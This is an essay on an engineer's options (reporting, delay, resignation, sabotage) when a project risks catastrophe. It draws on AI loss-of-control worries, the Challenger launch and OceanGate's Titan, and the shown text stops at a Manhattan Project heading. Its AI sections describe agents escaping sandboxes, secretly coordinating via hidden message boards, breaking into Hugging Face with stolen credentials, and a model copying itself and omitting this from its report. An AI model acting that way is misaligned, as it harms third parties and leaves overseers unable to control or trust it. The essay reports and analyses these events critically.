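# Report, slow down, resign or sabotage: what an engineer may do about a project they believe could end in loss of control

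## What an insider can do about a dangerous project

An insider is someone, such as an employee, contractor or adviser, who has access to a project that outsiders lack. Insiders who come to believe that their project could cause a catastrophe must decide whether to report the danger, slow the work, resign or sabotage it. Rocket engineers and nuclear physicists faced this choice in the twentieth century, and safety researchers at AI companies face it now, mostly because the systems they help build might escape human control.

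Imagine a safety engineer at one of these companies who is testing a new model before her colleagues build on it. In a few of several hundred runs, the model gets past the restrictions on its test environment, starts a copy of itself on a machine it has no permission to use, and leaves this out of its summary of the work. She can't tell from so few cases how often this would happen in ordinary use, but she thinks the next version, with more computing power behind it, might escape the company's control altogether. Her manager has read the same logs, but he thinks the team can patch the gaps as it goes, and he wants the next training run to start on schedule.

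Real employees have described views close to the engineer's. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many staff at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, and others think the companies should stop training new models. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company, and OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. These sources chose to talk to a reporter and may not represent the workforce, but disagreements like the one between the engineer and her manager clearly happen.

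### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Official definitions differ in how much they require, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two. The first International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, requires that one or more systems already operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The engineer's logs are therefore decent evidence of a risk in the European sense, but very weak evidence that the situation Bengio's report describes is coming.

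According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loss of control could involve one system or many, could be accidental or intentional, and could be caused by people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

The worry about loss of control became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own by writing and running code. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with limited access to the outside world. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had discovered that they could leave messages for one another as files on an internal server that supplied software packages. The first message dates from 12 May. On 26 May an agent used the same server to reach the internet. In early July the agents'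 traffic brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July one of them collected publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two days agents used the credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and take more passwords from its production systems. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that outside investigators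 counted about 700 agents that took part, out of roughly 1,200 that coordinated in secret.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the episode largely to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The break-in did not raise the scores, because most of the agents already had the right answer and OpenAI's grading code never checked how they had found it. A security alert on 19 July led staff to stop the test runs, and a day later they connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but it does not meet the stricter definition of loss of control, because people were able to stop the agents.

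The weeks before the break-in matter more to the question of what insiders can do than the break-in itself. One OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the server failure in July did not grasp what this meant. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had also e-mailed top executives months earlier to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes all security reports seriously and has internal channels for them. Nobody can show that a better answer to those e-mails would have prevented the attack, but they did concern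 testing, the stage of work at which it happened.

Outsiders would have had trouble raising the same alarm. Even when OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse the attack, it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The first messages and the first unauthorised internet access came well before 7 July.

### The options

An engineer can blow the whistle, which means disclosing a danger or wrong they learned of through their work to someone able to act on it. They can report internally, for example to a senior executive, safety committee or board member, or externally, for example to a regulator, legislator or journalist. Some ethicists use the word "whistleblowing" more narrowly. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* reserves it for people who take serious wrongdoing to a party they are "not authorized to contact", which would exclude an engineer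 who uses the company's own hotline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives an example of such an internal channel, quoting Microsoft's promise that employees can raise concerns about its AI safety framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation (punishment by the employer, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit).

She can also openly refuse to do a particular task, such as helping to set up the next training run. If a colleague takes over, the project loses almost no time. Refusal becomes open delay when it slows the project. The clearest form is withholding an approval that the company's rules require before work can continue.

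An engineer who resigns ends her part in the project. She can resign silently, keeping her reasons to herself, or publicly, stating them. Either way, she gives up her access and can no longer see what the company does.

The remaining options depend on concealment. In a covert slowdown, the engineer deliberately does less or worse work while appearing to cooperate. She might leave a fault unfixed, or ask for repeat tests she knows are pointless. In sabotage, she secretly damages the project's equipment, data or results to stop or delay it, for example by corrupting the stored files of a half-trained model.

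The options differ in whether they are open or secret, whether they fall within the engineer's authority, and whether she can undo them.

| Option | Open or secret? | Within her authority? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Open, though she may stay anonymous | Yes, through the company's channels | Mostly; she can correct or withdraw it |
| External report | Either | Depends on law and contract | No; the information stays out |
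| Refusing a task | Open | Often disputed | Yes |
| Open delay | Open | Yes, if her role includes approval | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Silent resignation | Open act, secret reasons | Yes | Rarely |
| Public resignation | Open | Leaving, yes; her duty of confidentiality limits what she may say | No |
| Covert slowdown | Secret | No | In part; lost time and false results remain |
| Sabotage | Secret | No | Seldom |

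Openness matters mainly because the engineer may be mistaken. If she reports the logs or refuses to sign, her manager has to answer her, and someone may point out that a fault in the test produced the alarming runs. Nobody can correct her reasoning if she hides it. Secrecy is also a particularly awkward tool for a safety engineer because she mostly produces information. If she skews her results to slow the project, the company will make its decisions with worse evidence about the danger that worries her.

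The limits of an insider's authority can be unclear in practice, and she can lose her job over something she believed she was allowed to do. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after investigating a leak. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said he had permission to talk to the outside researcher at the centre of the inquiry, and all three deny sharing confidential material.

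An engineer has the most reason to begin with steps she can undo when her evidence is weak. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, followed roughly that order when he objected to a contract between Google and the Pentagon, according to NDTV. He reportedly got more than 250 colleagues to back a petition, sent the leadership a 25-page alternative, and then resigned in public. His complaint concerned weapons and surveillance, not loss of control. An engineer worried about loss of control could take the same steps, but she may not have time for them if the training run starts next week.

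She also has to target the decision that creates the danger, which may not be the public release. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was for internal research, and OpenAI never meant to release it. An engineer whose approval covers only public releases could have withheld that approval indefinitely without affecting the model.

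### How this differs from exposing fraud

Much of the thinking about whistleblowing concerns an employee who finds that the company is cheating or breaking the law. The engineer's case differs in several ways, each of which makes her position harder.

The project may be entirely lawful, and her manager has forged nothing. He has accepted a risk that she would not, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that no established mechanism exists for validating such decisions before a developer releases a model. Without clear wrongdoing, her disclosure may not count as whistleblowing. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, define it as revealing professional misconduct or breaches of democratic procedure that pose an immediate or even potential danger to the public interest. Her case involves a potential danger, but the misconduct is arguable unless risking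 other people's safety is itself misconduct. Kumar and Santoro add that legal protection usually covers reports of violations of a law, rule or regulation, though statutes differ in where they set the threshold.

The harm is also uncertain. An accountant who finds false invoices can show them to an auditor, who can check them against bank records. The engineer has a handful of test runs and a prediction about a model that does not yet exist. Her tests may overstate or understate the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise certain tasks as evaluations and behave differently in them than in ordinary use, that test conditions differ from the real world, and that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low. A competent manager can therefore look at her logs and disagree with her in good faith, which rarely happens with false invoices.

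Timing also matters. A court can compensate victims of fraud at least in part, and disclosing a fraud is useful even years later, but nobody can repair a permanent loss of control. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he left in the autumn of 2026, compared the AI companies with the nuclear industry and argued, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, that losing control of AI for good would do far more damage than any one reactor accident. If he is right, an insider who waits for proof may get it too late to use it. But this reasoning would also justify acting on almost no evidence, so it cannot settle the matter alone.

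Finally, if one AI company stops, rivals may still build something similar, whereas a company's fraud ends when that company stops committing it. OpenAI expects that many external models, including open-source ones, will soon match the capabilities behind the July attack. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, complained that his former employer and OpenAI care more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Such competition supports the replaceability argument, which holds that one person's departure changes little because someone else will do the work. This argument is stronger against quitting silently than against speaking out, because a replacement can take over the engineer's tests, but a public warning can also reach rivals' staff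 and regulators.

### What the choice depends on

The case for any action the engineer takes depends on how likely the danger is, how much her action would change it, what harm would follow if her belief is wrong, and who would bear the consequences. Anyone can estimate these factors numerically, but it helps to understand first why people disagree about each one.

The relevant probability is the chance that this project causes a catastrophe, given the safeguards the company will really apply. A model's escape from its sandbox in one engineer's test doesn't show that it will escape everyone's control, because further barriers remain, including monitoring, the limits of the model's abilities and the people who can switch machines off. The Hugging Face incident is evidence on both sides, since several barriers failed one after another before a late one held.

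How much her act changes the danger depends on whether anyone with power responds. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff who object loudly, or quit and speak out, have achieved a lot with modest effort. He thinks this is because many people at the companies want to do right and the companies fear losing the talent they need. He is campaigning for more of this pressure, so his assessment deserves some caution, and the two employees who e-mailed OpenAI's executives had no success. Philosophers also disagree about how much an act's effect should count. On the harm-preventing view that Oxford University Press describes, whistleblowing is justified if it starts a chain of events that prevents serious harm. The ethicist Michael Davis defends a rival view based on how guilt is distributed. On a view like his, the engineer could have good reason to stop taking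 part even if the training run goes ahead without her.

If an engineer is wrong about the danger, the harm she does depends heavily on which option she chooses. A mistaken internal report leads to some unnecessary meetings and perhaps some loss of credibility. Sabotage could destroy useful work, let a less careful company take the lead, and make managers distrust every safety researcher after her. The risk of a mistaken act also grows with the number of people who can act alone. Suppose twenty engineers can each stop a project, and nineteen rightly judge it safe. The project still stops if the twentieth wrongly judges it dangerous and acts. This is the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to be carried out when any one of several well-meaning people can do it alone. Reporting is much less prone to it than sabotage, because a report leaves the decision with somebody who can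 also ask the other nineteen.

An insider who blows the whistle is usually the first person harmed. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that employers and authorities often treat whistleblowers harshly, with demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison, and asks whether blowing the whistle is therefore beyond the call of duty. This treatment is a reason not to blame an engineer too quickly for staying quiet, but her silence also puts others at risk, since a catastrophe would hurt people who never had a say in the project, as the July attack hurt Hugging Face. Covert slowdown and sabotage harm others too. If they succeed, colleagues waste months on work that someone is secretly spoiling, and if the company discovers the damage, it may suspect people who had no part in it.

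## Refusing approval and going to the regulator: Challenger and OceanGate

In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger in the cold. Their managers withdrew the advice the same evening, and Challenger broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. In January 2018, David Lochridge, who ran marine operations at the submersible company OceanGate, reported safety defects in its craft Titan. OceanGate fired him, and he complained to a federal agency. Titan imploded in 2023, killing five people. The Thiokol engineers and Lochridge objected openly and mostly within their authority, so their cases are a fair test of what acting openly can achieve when the people in charge want to go ahead.

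### The night before the Challenger launch

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with pairs of rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had listed the O-rings since 1982 as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA restricted launches in July 1985 after finding a damaged seal, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at its Marshall Space Flight Center, waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, had already warned his managers in a memo (reproduced by the Online Ethics Center) that without a team dedicated to the problem they stood "in jeopardy of losing a flight".

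On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. One of them, Robert Ebeling, telephoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the site. McDonald alerted NASA, which arranged a conference call. He asked that Thiokol's engineers, rather than its programme managers, decide what temperature was safe. Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting*, his account of the evening, that the engineers had less than an hour to prepare their fourteen charts.

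They argued that the O-rings might seal too slowly in the cold. When a booster ignites, the pressure inside bends the joint and opens a gap, which an O-ring has to fill within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is harder and responds more slowly. Boisjoly compared it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring was slow, hot gas could blow past it, and the second ring was a reliable backup only for about the first 170 milliseconds. After 330 milliseconds, the joint would probably have opened too far for the second ring to seal.

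Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, therefore recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The engineers expected about 29°F (−2°C) at the scheduled launch time. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, told Mulloy that he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that the advice appalled him but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

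Mulloy then argued that the data were inconclusive, and Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to talk with his colleagues, but they took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and fellow engineer Arnold Thompson tried again to explain the problem, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of soot from earlier flights. Both gave up when the managers stopped responding. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four executives voted without the engineers. Kilminster went back on the line and recommended launching.

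A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke, including Boisjoly, who was still in the room. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he accepted management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, so he saw no point in doing more. His silence may have mattered, because William Lucas, who directed the Marshall centre, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

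McDonald kept arguing in Florida. He told NASA that nobody had qualified the whole motor for such cold, that ice was forming on the launch pad, and that rough seas had driven off the ships meant to recover the boosters. NASA's managers answered that these things weren't his concern. McDonald said he had also refused to sign the new recommendation, although Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, since Kilminster normally signed these documents. Kilminster did sign it, so McDonald's refusal didn't delay the launch. In a call late that night, Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about the recovery ships. They also talked about the ice, but Mulloy didn't mention the argument over the O-rings. Aldrich decided to go ahead, and the officials who gave the final clearance weren't told about the argument either. The launch director, Gene Thomas,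 told the commission he would not have launched if he had known about the temperature limit.

Boisjoly and McDonald both told the commission about the call, in public and against their employer's interests. Thiokol then took McDonald off his job. After members of Congress protested, the company reinstated him and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, who went on leave with symptoms of trauma and never returned to the company. He spent much of the rest of his life lecturing on engineering ethics. Ebeling, who had raised the alarm but had not confronted the managers, said on television ten years later that he should have done more.

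### How good the engineers' evidence was

NASA's managers had some reason to doubt the engineers. When they asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get better data since October. His main evidence was a comparison of two flights. On the coldest flight, at 53°F, hot gas had blown past the first ring and blackened the grease behind it over a wide arc. On the other, at 75°F, gas had also got past a ring but left less soot, so cold could not be the only cause. Four test motors fired at 47 to 52°F had not leaked, nor had rings tested in the laboratory at 30°F.

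Boisjoly had answers to the last two points. Workers had repaired the putty in the test motors' joints by hand before firing them, which they could not do on a real booster. The laboratory rings sat in a solid block of metal that could not bend open as a real joint does. These are good answers, but they show only that the reassuring tests were weak, not that the seals would fail. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported at the time that NASA officials told the commission the engineers' data "didn't hold together".

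The flight records supported a stronger case. The engineers had compared only flights with damaged O-rings. The commission later counted every earlier flight and found damage on all four at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, criticised the engineers in *Visual Explanations* (1997) for leaving out the undamaged flights. He thought they had reached the right conclusion but hidden it by putting temperatures and damage on separate charts, when a single graph of all the flights would have made the danger plain. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte's graph mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and that the engineers did not have all the figures he plotted. This seems a fair defence of people who had an hour to prepare, but the omission made it much easier for NASA to say that temperature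 made no difference.

Even a perfect chart would have shown only a probability. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated from the earlier flights that the risk of catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. If 13% is about right, Challenger was likely to fly safely, and if it had, Boisjoly would have looked like an alarmist.

### David Lochridge's inspection of Titan

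OceanGate, a company near Seattle, built Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre tube glued to titanium ends. No government or recognised standards body had registered, inspected or certified the vessel. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the company treated people who objected.

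Lochridge was an experienced submersible pilot, and his job made him responsible for the safety of crew and clients. He said that chief executive Stockton Rush and the Director of Engineering had largely sidelined him. In December 2017 he began a formal inspection of the submersible before the engineers handed it over to his team. The report he delivered on 18 January 2018 listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and he did not want the submersible used in the coming trials until the company had dealt with them.

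The next day he met for two hours with the Director of Engineering, two other managers and Rush, who recorded the conversation. Lochridge asked for more tests of the hull. He wanted the company to pressure-test it before anyone dived in it, as other submersible builders did, but Rush planned to take the first Titan to the depth of the Titanic with people aboard. According to Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, Lochridge had repeatedly asked to see documents on the hull's structural integrity, and Rush told him in the meeting that checking such things was "not everybody's job". Rush also warned him that he would probably lose his job. OceanGate fired him on 23 January, five days after he submitted the report, and explained in its letter that he and Rush were at an impasse over the hull.

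### The complaint and the lawsuit

On 6 February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety. He argued that OceanGate had broken the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids employers to punish seamen for reporting safety problems. His complaint was therefore about retaliation, with the danger to passengers as background. OSHA could investigate how OceanGate had treated him, but the Coast Guard regulated vessels.

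An OSHA investigator tried to pass the case to the U.S. Coast Guard, the one agency with authority over the craft. He e-mailed an official there on 26 February, but a later forensic search found that the official never received the message. Other e-mails from OSHA to the same person arrived normally. Lochridge told the Coast Guard that he had never contacted it about his concerns.

OceanGate sued Lochridge on 25 June 2018, claiming, among other things, that he had broken his confidentiality agreement by giving company information to OSHA. The OSHA investigator thought the suit was probably meant to silence a critic with legal costs, and called it "a big red flag". Washington State had no law against such suits, because its supreme court had struck down the old one in 2015. WebJosh's *Titan implosion could have been prevented, says OceanGate ex-director* reports that Lochridge countersued,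 and that eight months after his complaint a caseworker told him OSHA had not started investigating and had eleven cases ahead of his.

Lochridge withdrew the complaint on 13 December 2018, saying that the legal fight had taken an emotional toll and that he and his wife wanted it to end. OSHA's records describe the case as settled. The Coast Guard at one point dates the settlement to about a year and a half before August 2019, which must be a mistake because OSHA still listed the case as open in August 2018. The day before Lochridge withdrew the complaint, Rush had dived alone in Titan to 3,939 metres, and the company announced that the dive completely validated its engineering.

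The law Lochridge relied on can work. In July 2023, OSHA ruled that the shipping company Maersk Line had broken it by firing a seaman for reporting safety concerns, according to Security Magazine's *Whistleblower reinstated after reporting concerns to Coast Guard* (2023). OSHA stressed that seamen may go directly to the Coast Guard, whatever their company's reporting policy. Calling the Coast Guard directly and earlier might have served Lochridge better than his complaint did, although he could hardly have known that OSHA's e-mail would go missing.

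### The director who would not approve the dives

Tony Nissen, OceanGate's Director of Engineering, later managed to stop an expedition. He had attended the meeting that preceded Lochridge's dismissal. In the spring of 2019 Rush asked him to approve dives to the Titanic, and he refused. Nissen had seen data suggesting that the hull was flexing too much, and a passenger on a test dive had reported noises like gunshots. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, he argued that the hull was an untested prototype and that no safety standard existed for judging whether it was fit to carry people.

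Rush responded by scheduling more test dives. On 29 May, during an inspection before one of them, a pilot saw what looked like a crack in the inner layer of the hull. It turned out to be about four feet long, and Nissen told the company that nobody could safely repair it. OceanGate postponed the 2019 expedition, giving customers a different reason, and eventually scrapped the hull. It also fired Nissen, who said Rush told him that two board members wanted someone to take responsibility for the failure, and that it would not be Rush.

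This is the clearest success of open delay in either case. Nissen's refusal delayed the next deep dive by a few weeks, and in that time somebody found a defect that might have killed the people on board. It worked because Rush asked for Nissen's approval and, for a while, acted as though he needed it. He never needed Lochridge's approval in the same way. This protection lasted only as long as Nissen's job. The U.S. Coast Guard found that by the 2023 expedition OceanGate had left the post of Director of Engineering vacant, and that its remaining junior staff and contractors lacked the seniority to challenge Rush.

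### The implosion and the official findings

OceanGate built a second carbon-fibre hull and began taking customers to the Titanic in 2021. During the 2022 season, sensors recorded a marked change in how the hull deformed under pressure, but nobody at the company analysed the data properly. The craft spent most of the winter outdoors in Newfoundland. On 18 June 2023 it imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing Rush and the four people with him.

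The hull that failed was not the one Lochridge had inspected, so his report did not predict the exact fault. Investigators think the failure began in the glue at the forward end or in the carbon fibre near it. Their findings gave much stronger support to his broader complaint that the company meant to put people in a hull whose strength it had not established. The U.S. Coast Guard found that OceanGate never worked out how many dives the second hull could survive. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), from the NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator, also called the engineering process inadequate. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Lochridge testified an accident had been "inevitable".

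The Coast Guard called the deaths preventable. It listed the firing of senior staff and the fear of being fired among the primary causes, because they discouraged others from speaking up. It also called OSHA's failure to investigate in time, and poor coordination between the two agencies, a missed opportunity. It said early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon the Titanic dives. The investigators recommended a formal agreement between OSHA and the Coast Guard on handling such complaints, according to gCaptain's *Titan Tragedy Spurs Sweeping Safety Overhaul*.

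Lochridge believes that an OSHA investigation might have prevented the deaths. It's hard to be confident about this, because OSHA would have been examining his dismissal, and Rush had a long record of working around regulators, for instance by calling his passengers "mission specialists" and diving in international waters. But an inquiry in the spring of 2018 would have reached the Coast Guard before OceanGate had taken any customers to the Titanic, when it would have been easiest for the company to change its plans.

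### When is whistleblowing permitted, and when is it required?

Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, proposed the conditions from which most later writers on whistleblowing start. In his view, an employee may blow the whistle externally if:

1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to its employees or the public;
2. she has told her immediate superior about the danger and about her moral concern;
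3. her superior has done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the company's other channels, going as far as the board of directors if necessary.

She has a duty to do so only if, in addition:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right;
5. she has good reason to believe that going outside will bring about the necessary changes, and that success is worth the risk to herself.

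De George includes the last two conditions because whistleblowers usually suffer for what they do. He thinks morality can't demand that sacrifice from someone who probably won't be believed or won't change anything.

Lochridge meets the first condition if a serious risk of death counts as serious harm, and he easily meets the second, since he told the chief executive in writing and in person. The third is less certain, because a strict reader could say that he should also have written to the board. But Rush fired him four days after their meeting, and dismissing someone for an internal report more or less closes the company's internal channels to him. De George's conditions therefore permitted Lochridge to report outside the company.

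Whether the conditions required Lochridge to report depends on what he could prove. For the 26 components, he had an inspection report that any competent engineer could check. For the hull he had much less, because OceanGate held the structural data and would not show it to him. An awkward feature of the fourth condition is that a company can release its employees from the duty to report just by withholding the evidence. In March 2018, after Lochridge's complaint, more than twenty people in the submersible industry signed a letter urging Rush to follow established safety practice, which suggests that impartial experts found the worry reasonable.

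Whether Lochridge met the fifth condition depends on when it is applied. In February 2018 he had a federal law on his side and an agency to enforce it, so he had decent grounds for expecting some result. By December OceanGate had sued him and nobody had begun to examine his complaint, so any duty he may have had to persist was gone. That seems right for him, since few people would blame him for stopping. But it is a perverse rule for companies, because it means OceanGate could end his duty by suing him.

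### Davis's objection

The philosopher Michael Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that De George's account fits the known cases so badly that the exceptions "swamp the rule". He sees three mismatches. De George presents whistleblowing as a duty to prevent harm when the sacrifice is reasonable, but whistleblowers often lose their careers. Many well-known whistleblowers exposed wrongdoing that was not about to injure anyone. And whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they report, so a duty that depends on expecting success would hardly ever apply.

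Boisjoly is Davis's main example. Davis counts his testimony to the commission as the whistleblowing, because before the launch Boisjoly had raised his objections only within the company. The crew were already dead when he testified, yet most people think he was right to do so, not merely allowed to.

Defenders of De George reply that Davis has misread both the theory and the cases. They say Boisjoly's testimony could still protect later crews, who would have flown with the same joint. They also say the theory requires only a reasonable expectation of success beforehand, so whistleblowers who had good prospects and failed don't refute it, however many there are. These replies work fairly well for Boisjoly's case, but less well for whistleblowers who could see from the start that they would probably lose.

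Davis would replace the duty to prevent harm with a duty to avoid complicity, meaning contributing to a wrong through one's own work. On his theory, an employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, believes the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and believes her work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She does not have to expect success, and the wrong does not have to injure anyone.

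This explains Nissen's refusal well. His approval would have been his contribution to the dives, and he withheld it. It also fits Boisjoly, whose managers had just used his test results to justify a launch he opposed. It gives an odd result for Lochridge. As operations director he would have been preparing and piloting dives he considered unsafe, so he had a strong reason to object while he worked at OceanGate. Once Rush fired him, he was no longer contributing. Davis could say that Lochridge's earlier work still helped the company, but that's a weak basis for a duty to face a lawsuit. De George's theory avoids this problem, because the passengers were in as much danger after 23 January as before it.

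A theory of complicity also makes it too easy to justify resigning quietly, since an engineer who resigns has stopped contributing, whatever happens to the people at risk. A secretary who comes across the same evidence may never have contributed, yet most of us would think both had some reason to warn somebody. De George seems closer to the truth about why outsiders need to hear of a danger, but Davis better explains why an engineer shouldn't sign a document she believes is false, even if someone else will sign it anyway.

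### When the danger is only probable

Both theories are hardest to apply to the kind of danger these engineers saw. De George's first condition is about harm that a product *will* do, which nobody at Thiokol could have shown. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong about five of Challenger's six booster joints, which held that morning.

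The condition makes more sense if it covers a serious *risk* of harm. An employee's evidence then has to show how large the risk is, not that the accident will happen. This makes the duty possible to meet, but an impartial observer who accepted a 13% chance of disaster as the correct estimate would still have to decide whether the launch was worth the risk. De George offers no threshold. A natural suggestion is to require a lower probability when more people could die or the damage would be harder to reverse. This is plausible, but it also makes whistleblowing on weak evidence easier to justify whenever someone can describe a large enough catastrophe.

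For Davis, the question is whether imposing the risk is itself a serious wrong. If it is, the employee's duty doesn't depend on whether the accident happens, and launching Challenger would have been wrong even if the crew had landed safely. Whether imposing the risk is a serious wrong depends largely on what the people at risk have been told. Challenger's crew didn't know about the argument over the seals. Titan's passengers knew they were taking some risk, but the U.S. Coast Guard found that Rush had misled them about the craft's safety margins and testing. Davis also requires the employee's beliefs to be true. An engineer with good evidence of a risk that turns out not to exist would have an excuse for speaking but no duty to speak, and she can't tell in advance whether she has the duty or only the excuse. De George's requirement of convincing evidence is more useful to her because she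 can check whether she meets it.

### Who should have to prove their case?

The Challenger engineers lost largely because NASA changed what they had to prove. Boisjoly writes that NASA had always made contractors show that it was safe to fly. Mulloy complained that the data were inconclusive, and that night he treated this as a reason to launch, although by the usual standard it was a reason not to. Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he did not realize until several days later that he and his colleagues had started looking for proof that the motor wouldn't work. When they could not find it, they gave in.

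Mulloy had serious reasons to object to the new temperature limit that Thiokol proposed on the eve of the launch. The shuttle had flown 24 times under launch rules that set no limit on joint temperature, and he worried that a 53°F rule might ground it until April. More generally, somebody can raise an unquantified doubt about any flight. If every such doubt stopped a launch, NASA would never fly, and the most risk-averse engineer would in effect run the programme.

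A disastrous launch would have been far worse than an unnecessary delay, though. Going by Dalal and colleagues' figures, waiting for 60°F would have cut the chance of disaster by something like 11 percentage points. Waiting was therefore the better choice unless it did more than about a ninth as much harm as losing a shuttle and seven people. Thiokol's first proposal that day was to wait only until noon or the afternoon. Even a delay of several weeks would probably have been better than launching.

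A reasonable rule can also address Mulloy's worry. The objector should first have to show that a project is about to go beyond the conditions in which it has been tested, and plausibly explain what might go wrong. Those who want to proceed should then have to show that it is safe. A vague bad feeling would not be enough to stop a project. The Thiokol engineers would have won under this rule, since everyone on the call agreed that the O-rings would be more than 20°F colder than on any previous flight, and Boisjoly could explain how cold might make the seal fail. Lochridge would have won too, because no one had tested Titan's hull at the depth where Rush planned to take passengers.

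The rule is more demanding for the safety engineer with the worrying logs. Her company trains each new model to gain abilities that earlier models lacked, so almost every training run goes beyond tested conditions, and she could object to nearly all of them. Her manager would say that this amounts to a ban on training new models. She could reply that it is a ban only if the company cannot show that the next model is safe to train, and that if it can't, he should be as worried as she is.

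The rule also needs someone who can enforce it. Thiokol's engineers could advise, but four executives could outvote them. Rush was able to fire Lochridge for writing a report. Only Nissen's refusal forced the company to look for evidence of safety, and the extra tests revealed a cracked hull.

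## Leaving quietly or staying to petition: the Manhattan Project

Unlike Nissen at OceanGate, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, had no approval to withhold. Those who came to doubt the project could leave, or stay and try to persuade the government. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in December 1944 and kept his reasons secret. In the summer of 1945 James Franck, Leo Szilard and dozens of their colleagues in Chicago stayed, and asked the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. None of them stopped the bombing of Hiroshima, though for different reasons.

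### Why Rotblat joined and why he left

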